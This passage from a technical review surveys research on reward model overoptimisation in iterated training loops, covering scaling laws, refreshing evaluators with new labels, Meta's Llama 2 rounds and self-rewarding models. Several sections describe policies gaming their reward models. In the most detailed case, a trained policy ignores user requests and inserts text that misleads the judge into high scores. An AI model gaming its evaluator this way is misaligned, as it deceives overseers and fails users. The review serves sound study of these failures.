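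This theory relies heavily on the assumption that all wrong responses are alike. In the three-kind example, TPR − FPR starts at 0.72, so the theory would predict steady progress, but after three rounds the difference has fallen to −0.04. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training, and their equation then gives the right direction at each moment, but one cannot tell from measurements at the start where the loop will finish.

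### Graded scores

Many loops rank responses instead of passing or failing them. If the earlier evaluator's scores add an independent normal error to true quality, and both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest-scoring of 16 responses has an average score of about 2.50 and an average true quality of 1.25. A perfect evaluator would pick a response with an average quality of 1.77.

The response that wins is usually both good and lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. With averages set to zero, the expected true quality of a response with score r is

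$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid r] = r\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

If the error has three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of any gain in score is real.

Further rounds widen the gap between score and quality, but quality keeps improving. Three ideal rounds of best of 4, which are equivalent to best of 64, give an average score of 3.3 and an average quality of 1.7. Selection depends only on the score, so it doesn't change the average quality of responses with the same score. As long as there are no other kinds of error, true quality keeps rising with the score.

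### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues experimented with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, but later work still starts from their design. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a policy against the smaller models. Because the gold model could score any response, they could track true quality, which they defined as the gold model's score, throughout the optimisation.

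The gold score first rose and then fell while the smaller model's score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for online reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The coefficient α gives the initial benefit and β the damage that builds up later. Under best of n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it up to n = 60,000, which is equivalent to going from five ideal rounds of best of 4 to nearly eight.

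Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could go further before quality fell. More labels helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. The formula for reinforcement learning implies that retraining the reward model k times along the way would add βd log k to the final gold score, if the coefficients stayed the same each time.

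*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length in the training objective did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) add the amount of preference data as a variable in the scaling law. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and their formula accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

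### Why true quality falls

Independent normal errors can't explain the fall in quality, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to responses unlike any that the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to favour length without limit. Strong selection then finds answers so long that the extra length no longer makes them better.

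A rare fault is enough to produce the whole curve. This example keeps the equal variances and adds the earlier one-in-1,000 fault that earns the highest possible score. It assumes that faulty responses are of average quality, which is zero on this scale.

| Ideal rounds of best of 4 | Responses with the fault (%) | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.23 |
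| 3 | 6.2 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 22.6 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 64.1 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 98.3 | 0.04 |

The policy appears to improve for four rounds, then loses all of the gain in the next two. If faulty responses were worse than average, it would finish below its starting point. With random verdicts, the same kind of failure took dozens of rounds. It happens much faster with best-of-n selection because only the top-ranked response is rewarded, so the share of responses with a fault that always ranks first roughly quadruples each round until the fault is common.

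The fault is an extreme case of heavy-tailed error, in which very large errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, even under a KL penalty, some policies earn arbitrarily high scores while being no better than the model they started from. It also proves that if the errors are light-tailed, the best policy under the penalty can reach any level of true quality, provided the penalty is weak enough.

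The reason is that the penalty grows only logarithmically as the favored responses get rarer. Raising the probability of a group of responses from p to ε adds about ε log(ε/p) nats to the penalty. Suppose errors above z have probability 1/z³, so that errors above 1,000 occur in one response in a billion. Giving those responses 1% of the probability adds 0.15 nats and raises the average score by at least 10 points. Giving errors above a million 0.01% of the probability adds just 0.003 nats and raises the average score by at least 100 points. The score gained per nat therefore increases as the policy favors larger errors, while the true quality of almost all its responses stays the same. If errors are normally distributed, giving 1% of the probability to errors above 10 adds 0.48 nats and raises the average score by only about a tenth of a point.

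Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with light-tailed error. This is reassuring about those models, though they expect that future sources of reward could be heavy-tailed. A select-and-tune loop also can't learn from responses it never samples, so errors that occur once in a billion responses matter less than those that occur once in a thousand or ten thousand.

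### Reasoning judges as the reward

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the gold-standard design in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* to test whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to exploit than one that scores immediately. They trained the policies by online reinforcement learning with GRPO, so the results apply to select-and-tune loops only by analogy.

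OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b served as the gold-standard judge and scored responses from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of its verdicts to fine-tune Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges. The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges also learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then trained further with reinforcement learning to match its scores. Each judge then supplied the reward for up to 1,200 steps of policy training. The three policies trained this way had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the gold judge scored their responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

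Nearly every policy received close to the maximum score from the judge that trained it, but the gold judge's scores diverged. In the table, an agreement of 100 means that the judge always matches the gold judge.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's grading criteria | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
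| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge's examples | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge's examples | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement on a fixed set of responses poorly predicted how well training with it would work. The gold judge gave high ratings to policies trained with the judge that had the lowest agreement in the table, but not to those trained with the judge that had the highest. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the decline, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. 8B judges that learned to reason in about 43 tokens led to a worse decline than those that used about 200, and neither did as well as judges that used nearly 1,000.

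The reasoning judges did not solve the problem, although they had seemed to. The researchers inspected about 100 responses from the best-scoring policy, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it consistently failed to do what the user had asked and included text that misled the judge into giving a high score. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to guard against this didn't work. The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, which placed it between two far larger 2025 models, OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another version, trained with a judge that compares pairs of responses, reached 86.2%, close to o3's 86.8%. The policies that started from Qwen models did not perform at this level.

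The smaller judges stand in for the gold judge. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges exploited cases where those judges disagreed with the gold judge, so the gold judge could detect the exploitation. A smaller judge that had learned the gold judge's reasoning disagreed with it less, and the Llama policy exploited a weakness that both judges shared. This shared weakness also limits what the older overoptimisation curves show, because they treat the gold model's score as true quality. A rising gold score is evidence of quality only while the policy is not exploiting the gold model itself.

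It is unclear how much of this carries over to a loop of three or four rounds. With the reasoning judges, the gold score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which suggests the policies took a long time to find a strategy that worked. A short loop may end before the policy finds one. But if a response that exploits the evaluator turns up in the samples, best-of-n selection will keep it, and the model will produce more like it in the next round.

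### Theories of repeated training on curated data

Mathematical work on repeated training asks where the process ends if developers never stop it. The answers differ mainly because the assumptions do.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that selection leads to the starting model's top-scoring outputs, assuming that the model can represent any distribution, that samples are unlimited, and that scores are bounded and fixed. Their proof does not establish anything about true quality. The final policy is exactly as good as those top-scoring outputs, so an imperfect evaluator changes what the model converges to as well as how fast it converges.

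Their experiments with a generator of small images show how a harmless-looking score can do this. The researchers scored each image by how confident a classifier was about its content. They had no preferred subject, but the classifier was more confident about some of the ten classes of image than others, so their shares became more and more unequal over ten rounds.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about a single round. In their model a generator labels examples and gets a share p of the labels wrong. A verifier keeps correct examples with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ, independently of each other, and a simple linear classifier learns from what remains. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfect if

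$$p < p_* = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi},$$

and perfectly wrong if p is larger. The condition means only that correct examples must outnumber wrong ones after filtering. A lenient verifier with φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.7 can cope with an error rate of up to 56%.

This learner takes something like a majority vote, so a minority of scattered errors has no effect on it, whereas the ideal policy in the earlier calculations copies its data, including the errors. Language models probably do some of each. They can average out mistakes that follow no pattern, but a convincing error that recurs in the same form is a pattern, and independent selection rules out that case. Feng and colleagues also tested the idea on news summaries. Llama-2 learned more from its own summaries when it selected them itself than when Llama-3 did, so a stronger model isn't automatically a better selector.

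Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, allow the verifier to be consistently biased. Their model estimates the coefficients of a linear equation, generates new data from its estimate, keeps the points that the verifier rates as plausible, and estimates again. The verifier rates plausibility by distance from its own assumed coefficients, and in the long run the estimate converges to those coefficients. A stricter verifier changes how fast the estimate converges but not the values it converges to.

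A one-dimensional example shows why early gains can reverse. Suppose the true coefficient is 2.0, the verifier is biased towards 2.3, and the model's first estimate, from a little real data, is 1.2. As the estimate moves towards 2.3, it passes close to 2.0, so the model improves and then gets slightly worse. It finishes 0.3 from the truth, still better than the 0.8 it began with. Had the first estimate been 1.9, the same verifier would have made it worse. A biased verifier is therefore useful as long as the model's errors are larger than its own. Yi and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in an image generator and in a small language model trained to summarise news.

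### Data from outside the loop

In all three theories, the final policy depends on the evaluator because nothing else enters the loop. When Ferbach and colleagues used real images for two thirds of each round's data, the ten classes stayed roughly equal and the average score still rose before levelling off. They also proved a limit on how far a model trained on such a mixture can drift from the reference. For example, if people pick one of four outputs and the picks make up a fifth of the data, the KL divergence never exceeds 1.39 nats, however many rounds are run.

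In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let the evaluator change instead of keeping it fixed. In their model, people come to like what the generator shows them. If the generator trains only on the outputs people choose, a small initial advantage grows until one output dominates, and which output dominates depends on the starting point. If reference data makes up a large enough share of the training data, the process converges to the same result from any starting point.

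The content of that data matters as much as its share. If the judge again gives fresh random verdicts and half of each round's data comes from the starting policy, convincing errors stay below 8%. But the starting policy's plain errors return in every round, and accuracy settles at 68%. The loop without any protection is more accurate than that for its first 28 rounds.

Correct solutions from people work far better. If they make up a share s of the data, convincing errors eventually die out as long as

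$$(1-s)\cdot\frac{0.95}{0.90} < 1,$$

that is, once s exceeds 5.3%. At a share of 10%, convincing errors peak at 8% after two rounds and then shrink by about a twentieth per round. The required share depends on how strongly the judge prefers the error. For the stricter judge that accepts only 60% of correct responses, it is 37%.

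## Refreshing the evaluator with new labels

Developers can correct a faulty evaluator by collecting new preference labels on the current policy's responses between rounds and retraining the reward model with them. Human-written solutions and other outside data limit how much a faulty evaluator can affect the policy, but don't correct the evaluator itself.

### Why old labels mislead

A reward model trained on the starting policy's responses can learn to favour length without limit. To see why new labels help, suppose an answer's quality depends only on its length and equals 4z − z², where z is the length in hundreds of words. Quality then rises up to 200 words and falls after that. The starting policy writes answers of about 100 words, and the reward model can only fit a straight line. The best line for those answers rises by 2 points per 100 words and ranks them well. Selection then makes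 the answers longer. Around 300 words, extra length lowers quality at a rate of 2 points per 100 words, but the reward model's score still rises by 2 points per 100 words.

More labels on 100-word answers would only confirm the same line. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, express this generally. Let θ° be the reward model's best parameters for unlimited labels on the starting policy's responses, and θ* the best parameters for labels on the current policy's responses. Then

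$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_t}(\theta^\circ) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_{\pi_t}(\theta^*),$$

where the loss measures how badly the reward model predicts preferences between the current policy's responses. The two sides are equal at the start and generally separate as the policy moves. A reward model that could represent people's preferences exactly would avoid the problem, given unlimited labels, but real reward models are simpler than the preferences they imitate.

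New labels on 300-word answers would reverse the slope of the line, and the next round would favour shorter answers. New labels also help with rare faults. In the earlier example, one response in 1,000 had a fault that earned the highest possible score. If people compare 1,000 pairs from the starting policy, only about two of the 2,000 responses will have the fault, which gives the evaluator very little to learn from. After three ideal rounds of best of 4, about 124 of 2,000 would have it. Selection makes the evaluator's worst mistakes common, so they appear often in the next batch of labels. This helps only if the labellers recognise the fault, because if they like it too, their labels will reinforce the mistake.

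### Labels, weights, scores and stored data

Developers can refresh different parts of the loop, and changing one part doesn't automatically update the others.

| Operation | What it changes | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling new responses | The comparisons available for training the evaluator | The evaluator's weights and scores |
| Retraining the evaluator | The scores it gives from now on | Scores already stored with old responses |
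| Re-scoring stored responses | Which old responses count as good | The evaluator's remaining mistakes |
| Discarding old data | What the next policy or evaluator learns from | Anything that existing weights have already learned |

After retraining the reward model, developers can easily forget to re-score stored responses. Suppose the first reward model gave a bad response a very high score, and the response entered a pool that developers reuse each round. The retrained model may score it low, but the pool still contains the old score, so the next policy trains on the response again. Re-scoring needs no new labels or samples, only one more pass through the reward model for each stored response. In a pool of DPO pairs, it can also show that a pair's winner and loser should be swapped.

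Developers can also retrain without new labels. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old comparisons but give more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce:

$$w(y_w, y_l) = \frac{\pi_t(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_t(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}.$$

They tested this with PPO on a summarisation task, using an 8-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. With Pythia-1B as the policy, ordinary PPO produced summaries that beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. When they retrained the reward model twice during training, the figure was 73.6%.

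Much of this gain may come from resetting the reference for the KL penalty to the latest policy, which the researchers also did at each retraining. In a separate comparison with one run per method, the new reference alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The weights can have had little influence, because the researchers raised them to the power 0.001 to keep them stable. With that exponent, a pair that the new policy is 10⁴⁰ times more likely to produce counts only about 10% more. Weighting also can't help with a fault that never appeared in the labelled responses.

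*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead adapts the reward model to the updated policy's unlabelled responses after each epoch of PPO, and reports that the policy then improves faster.

How often to refresh depends partly on compute. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a schedule that collects 400 batches of comparisons from the latest policy, retrains both the reward model and the policy from their starting weights on all the data so far, and repeats. Refreshing more often improves the result, but each refresh means training two new models. The paper's own method avoids the retraining by updating both models a little as each new batch arrives.

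### Scores from different versions

Retraining the reward model can change its scores even if the ranking of responses stays the same. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only score differences, so the new model's scores can all be higher or lower than the old one's. The spread of the scores can change too, because a reward model that predicts labels more confidently gives the same responses scores that are further apart.

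Suppose version 1 of a reward model gives four responses scores of 0.2, 0.8, 1.4 and 2.0, and version 2 gives the same responses 1.4, 2.6, 3.8 and 5.0. The ranking is identical, but a threshold of 1.5 keeps one response under version 1 and three under version 2. If scores from both versions were pooled, the second-worst response under version 2 (2.6) would rank above the best one under version 1 (2.0).

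Best-of-n selection avoids this if the same version scores all n responses. When selecting by a threshold, developers can standardise each version's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In the example, both versions then give −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* uses this step to compare reward models and proves that it removes any difference in zero point and spread.

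A threshold on standardised scores represents about the same quality in every round only if each version of the evaluator scores one fixed set of responses and developers take the mean and standard deviation from that set. If they use each round's own responses instead, a threshold of 1 keeps roughly the top 16% every time (assuming a normal distribution), whether the policy has improved or got worse.

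A threshold's error rates also apply to only one version of the evaluator. For the chat models in *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) treated a safety score below 0.15 as a sign of an unsafe response. On their test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe responses scored above it. Developers would have to measure both figures again after retraining the evaluator. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends recording thresholds and normalisation with the reward model's version, and tracking rejection rates. A sudden jump in the rejection rate right after a refresh could mean that the threshold no longer fits.

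### Llama 2 and its successors at Meta

Meta regularly updated its reward models with new labels while tuning Llama 2-Chat in rounds on its own best-scored responses. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses from different versions of the model, and rated how much better their choice was. Meta collected these labels in weekly batches, for a total of over 1.4 million comparisons. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model can quickly become less accurate when the model being tuned changes, so they gathered labels on the latest models' responses before each new round of tuning.

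They trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, since the two goals sometimes conflict. The helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of its test comparisons. Agreement was 80.7% when annotators found one response significantly better, but only 54.7%, little better than chance, when they saw almost no difference. Accuracy was still rising as more labels arrived.

The developers used the successive reward models to train five versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to V4, they used only rejection sampling, their name for best-of-n selection followed by fine-tuning. They then added PPO, starting from the model that rejection sampling had produced. For rejection sampling, they generated responses only with the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, and also fine-tuned the smaller models on the selected responses, a form of distillation. This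 avoided sampling from every model, but a bad response from the large model could end up in the training data for every size. Touvron and colleagues left the effects of the distillation for later study.

Until V3, each version learned only from responses that the previous version had written. The models improved overall, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing poems that rhyme. Restarting each version from the base model may have contributed, because the next model could then learn earlier versions' skills only from the latest selected responses, even if those rarely showed a particular skill. After V3, the developers added the best responses from all earlier rounds. They report that this solved the problem and considerably improved performance, but give no figures.

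The lost skill shows why it helps to treat labels and responses separately. Meta kept its old preference labels for training the reward models throughout, and the policy lost the skill only when Meta discarded old responses that the policy could have learned from. It is unclear how much the refreshes helped, because Meta didn't run a parallel version with a fixed reward model.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later loop at Meta for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The loop produced 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025. In each cycle, the developers collected new conversations and labels, trained reward models, and rebuilt the rejection-sampling data from recent user traffic. They also filtered the comparisons by how much the two responses differed in length and number of emoji, so that the reward models wouldn't learn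 to favor these superficial features.

Meta deployed eight of the versions after the public launch and tested each on randomly chosen users for a week. Seven increased engagement, with gains of up to 19.4% in engagement depth. These tests measure engagement, the developers' goal, directly rather than through the reward model. But a response that keeps someone chatting isn't necessarily good for them.

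### Four rounds with simulated labellers

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* reports controlled experiments that allow comparison between ways of refreshing the evaluator. The policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and the reward models had 70 million parameters or, in some runs, 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter gold model provided labels in place of humans and also measured true quality.

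In each round, the current policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model on these labels, then trained the policy against it with 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran four rounds, using eight random seeds for every setting except one, which had four. Every 300 steps, they tested the policy on 2,000 instructions it hadn't seen.

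With a restarted policy and pooled labels from all rounds, the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score shrank with each round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at large distances. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained under every method.

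The researchers compared training the reward model on only the latest 1,000 labels, on a sample of similar size from all rounds, and on all the labels. Using all the labels worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The mixed sample did slightly better than the latest labels alone.

Pooling also gives the reward model more data. By the fourth round it had 4,000 labels instead of 1,000, which would probably help by itself, given Gao and colleagues' results. No run used 4,000 labels from the starting policy alone, so it is unclear how much of pooling's advantage came from the variety of the labels and how much from their number. The number can't explain everything, though, because training on only the latest 1,000 labels also prevented the collapse seen in the first round, when the reward model had the same number of labels from the starting policy.

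The length example suggests why old labels remain useful. If only 300-word answers are labelled, the best-fitting line slopes down, so the reward model favours ever shorter answers and may push the policy below the best length. With equal numbers of labels on 100-word and 300-word answers, the two slopes cancel and length no longer affects the score. A reward model that could fit a curve would find the peak at 200 words.

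The researchers connect this to the more general question of whether retraining ever converges. It has converged if optimising a policy against the reward model, then retraining the reward model on the new responses, produces the same reward model. Known proofs of convergence assume that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's responses, which PPO generally doesn't guarantee.

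**Combining reward models.** Instead of pooling labels, developers can keep the reward models from earlier rounds and combine them. The researchers tried averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, combining gave no clear advantage over using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both worked much better, and by the fourth round they did almost as well as pooling the labels. Both methods require running every old reward model on every response. They are also sensitive to scale because the paper's formulas combine raw scores. A model whose scores vary more has more influence on the average, and one whose scores are lower overall can determine the minimum.

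**Restarting or continuing.** Restarting the policy from its original fine-tuned version in every round was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, which the researchers attribute to a loss of variety in its responses. As a compromise, they also tried starting each round from weights partway between the previous round's starting and final weights. With this method, the policy improved steadily on average, but runs that had badly overoptimised still didn't recover. The method worked better with the larger reward model.

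A better evaluator doesn't necessarily repair a policy that has already learned from a worse one. Restarting each round from the same checkpoint removes the damage but also limits how far the policy can move. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) takes a similar approach at a much larger scale to train a model that operates computers. It starts each supervised run from the same checkpoint and carries improvements over through new training data, including new demonstrations for tasks that the latest model failed.

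The researchers also compared the distribution of standardised scores from the reward model with that of the gold model. In every round, the distributions became more similar at first, then separated again as the policy moved further away. This comparison can reveal problems that an average hides, but it can also miss some. If the two models ranked the responses in opposite orders, symmetrical distributions would still look identical.

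These results may not carry over to select-and-tune loops. The models were tiny by current standards, and PPO moved them hundreds of nats from the initial policy, while three ideal rounds of best of 4 move a policy only 3.17 nats. PPO and selection use that distance differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a short loop may never reach the region where the first reward model collapsed. The simulated labels also came from a gold model that was consistent and defined true quality, so a new label could never be wrong. Human labellers disagree, get tired and share some of the evaluator's weaknesses, so their labels would probably do less to repair the evaluator.

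### New labels from a model

Human labels are expensive, so several methods retrain the reward model on labels that models produce. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, assume that if tuning has improved the policy, its new responses should be better than its old ones. They therefore label each new response as the winner and the old policy's response to the same prompt as the loser.

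They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy and an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, and split about 60,000 prompts into three parts. On the first part, the policy wrote five responses to each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO tuned the policy on the resulting pairs. On the second, the old and new policies supplied the pairs for retraining the reward model. The third part was for another round of policy tuning, with the retrained reward model ranking the responses.

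Some of the new labels are bound to be wrong, so the researchers removed a pair if the current reward model scored the new response lower than the old one by more than a standard deviation. They recalculated this limit in each round. They kept pairs with smaller disagreements because these might correct the reward model. They also mixed in pairs that the original reward model had labelled, to preserve what the reward model had already learned.

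The table compares this with rounds of DPO that use a fixed reward model. Both columns show win rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are adjusted for length.

| Training | Prompts for tuning the policy | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.1 | 20.6 |
| Fixed reward model, round 1 | 20,000 | 33.6 | 30.3 |
| Fixed reward model, round 2 | 40,000 | 43.4 | 33.3 |
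| Fixed reward model, round 3 | 60,000 | 47.2 | 34.7 |
| Mutual-Taught, round 1 | 20,000 | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| Mutual-Taught, round 2 | 40,000 | 54.1 | 38.4 |

Mutual-Taught was already 4.8 points ahead on AlpacaEval 2 after the first round, when both methods had used the same reward model, so the refreshed reward model can't explain all of its advantage. A different learning rate and Mutual-Taught's selection of the best checkpoint may explain that early lead. But Mutual-Taught also gained more in the second round, 15.7 points compared with 9.8, which is better evidence that retraining the reward model helped.

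Tests of the reward model support the same conclusion. The model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, rose from 84.7% to 87.0% after two updates, almost entirely because its accuracy on reasoning rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. When the original and final reward models chose among the policy's responses, GPT-4 preferred the final model's choice 67.3% of the time and the original's 12.2%. The final model was also more useful for tuning a different policy, Mistral-7B, which had a win rate of 46.8% with the final model and 42.0% with the original.

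The method's weakness is that the labels depend on the reward model they are meant to correct. The reward model trains the policy, the policy's new responses become the winners, and the same reward model filters the pairs. If it overrates long responses, the new policy will write longer ones, and the next reward model will learn to favour them. The results are consistent with this, since the average response on AlpacaEval 2 grew from 1,943 to 2,177 characters between the two rounds, even though the rule for choosing DPO winners favoured shorter responses. With a fixed reward model, the average was 1,930 characters after three rounds.

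Shi and colleagues split the 40,000 policy prompts into four smaller rounds to test when training should stop. In the first round, the reward model scored the new policy's response above the old one in 63.5% of comparisons, so the labels' assumption that new responses are better failed for over a third of the prompts. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.7% to 44.9% over three rounds, then fell to 40.3% in the fourth. A rule that stops training when the new policy wins fewer than 60% of comparisons would have caught the decline, since the figure had dropped to 57.7%. But the rule depends on the reward model's scores, so it could miss a decline if the reward model gives worse responses higher scores.

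Other results with model-made labels are less encouraging. Ackermann and colleagues tested an earlier method that retrains the reward model on synthetic labels for the current policy's responses. In three of four settings, the method did worse than PPO with the original reward model. On summaries by Qwen2.5-1.5B, for instance, its win rate was 72.8%, compared with 80.5% for PPO. They found no public code for the method, so they wrote their own version, which may perform worse than the original.

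A more independent source of labels could help. *Cooper* (2025) trains the policy and the reward model together during reinforcement learning, combines the reward model with rule-based checks, and reports better performance than with either reward alone. The method still needs an outside language model for the updates, which the paper lists as a limitation, and like a surrogate judge, it can inherit that model's mistakes.

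The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that reward signals a model generates entirely for itself often fail to produce a reliable evaluator, and that human preference data remains necessary. It also warns that the policy and the evaluator can adapt to each other until they settle on a new, better-hidden way of earning high scores.

Developers can also correct the score without retraining the reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a separate language model regularly reads 32 of the policy's latest responses with their scores and looks for ways the policy is exploiting the reward model. It describes each exploit it finds, and a judge checks later responses against these descriptions so that training can penalise matches. This method can respond to a new exploit during training without waiting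 for human labels, but only if the language model recognises the exploit and the judge detects it reliably.

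## Models that judge their own responses

The model being trained can also grade its own responses, so the loop needs no outside evaluator. Developers use the grades to choose which responses to train it on. People then need to label only a small starting set of examples, or none at all.

The argument for having a model judge its own responses starts from the claim that recognising a good response is easier than writing one. If so, a model can pick out responses that are better than its average, and tuning on them will make it a better writer. The model also grades by following written instructions, so tuning should make it a better judge too. Each round would then begin with better labels than the last. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that such a loop might produce better judges than the original human labels alone would allow.

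When a model judges its own responses, tuning can make it a worse judge. In the earlier twenty-round example, the judge is fixed, and convincing errors rise from 9.1% to 11.6% of correct responses and convincing errors combined over the first five rounds. The judge's bias can be measured as the logarithm of the ratio of its acceptance rate for convincing errors (initially 95%) to its acceptance rate for correct responses (initially 90%). If tuning halves this bias every round, the share of convincing errors levels off at 10%, but if tuning doubles it every round, the share reaches 35% after five rounds.

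### The generation-verification gap

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, make "easier to judge than to write" precise, following earlier work by Song and colleagues. They compare two accuracies:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{gen}} = \Pr[\,y \text{ is correct}\,], \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{ver}}(n) = \Pr[\,f(x, y_1,\dots,y_n) \text{ is correct}\,].$$

Acc_gen is the accuracy of a single response from the policy. Acc_ver is the accuracy of the response that a procedure f picks out of n responses. The procedure can be a judge or a majority vote, which picks the most common final answer. The generation-verification gap is positive when Acc_ver is higher than Acc_gen.

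Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering each problem in a set correctly. On three quarters of the problems, no single wrong answer makes up more than 10% of its responses. On the other quarter, half of its responses give the same wrong answer. With enough samples, a majority vote is right on 75% of the problems, which is 35 points better than a single response. That average gain includes a loss on the last quarter of the problems, where voting lowers accuracy from 40% to zero.

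Tuning closes this gap. If the model learns to give the voted answer every time, it is right on 75% of the problems, and another vote among its responses is also right on 75%. Further progress requires a better way of picking responses, which is why the claim that tuning improves judging is so important.

Whether there is a gap depends on the task and on how the model judges. Shafayat and colleagues measured a positive gap for majority voting on three mathematics tests. Written judgements are less dependable. Yuan and colleagues found that a model agreed with people's ranking of two responses 65.1% of the time when asked to add up points for five criteria, but only 26.6% of the time when asked to choose among five descriptions of quality. In tests from *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed with GPT-4 on 56% of 170 pairs of its own responses. Guessing would give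 50%, and a result from 170 pairs can easily be off by several points.

### Three versions of a self-rewarding model

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, before any chat training. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written responses from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and 1,630 examples of grading. To make the grading examples, they first fine-tuned a model on the human-written responses alone. They then used it to grade answers that people had already ranked, and kept the grades that put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. Training the judge therefore also involved selecting a model's outputs and fine-tuning on them.

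In each round after version 1, a separate fixed model wrote new prompts. The policy wrote four responses to each prompt and graded every response three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores formed a DPO pair, and the researchers dropped prompts where the scores were equal. They trained version 2 on 3,964 pairs, then trained it further on 6,942 new ones to produce version 3.

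| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees with people on a pair (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
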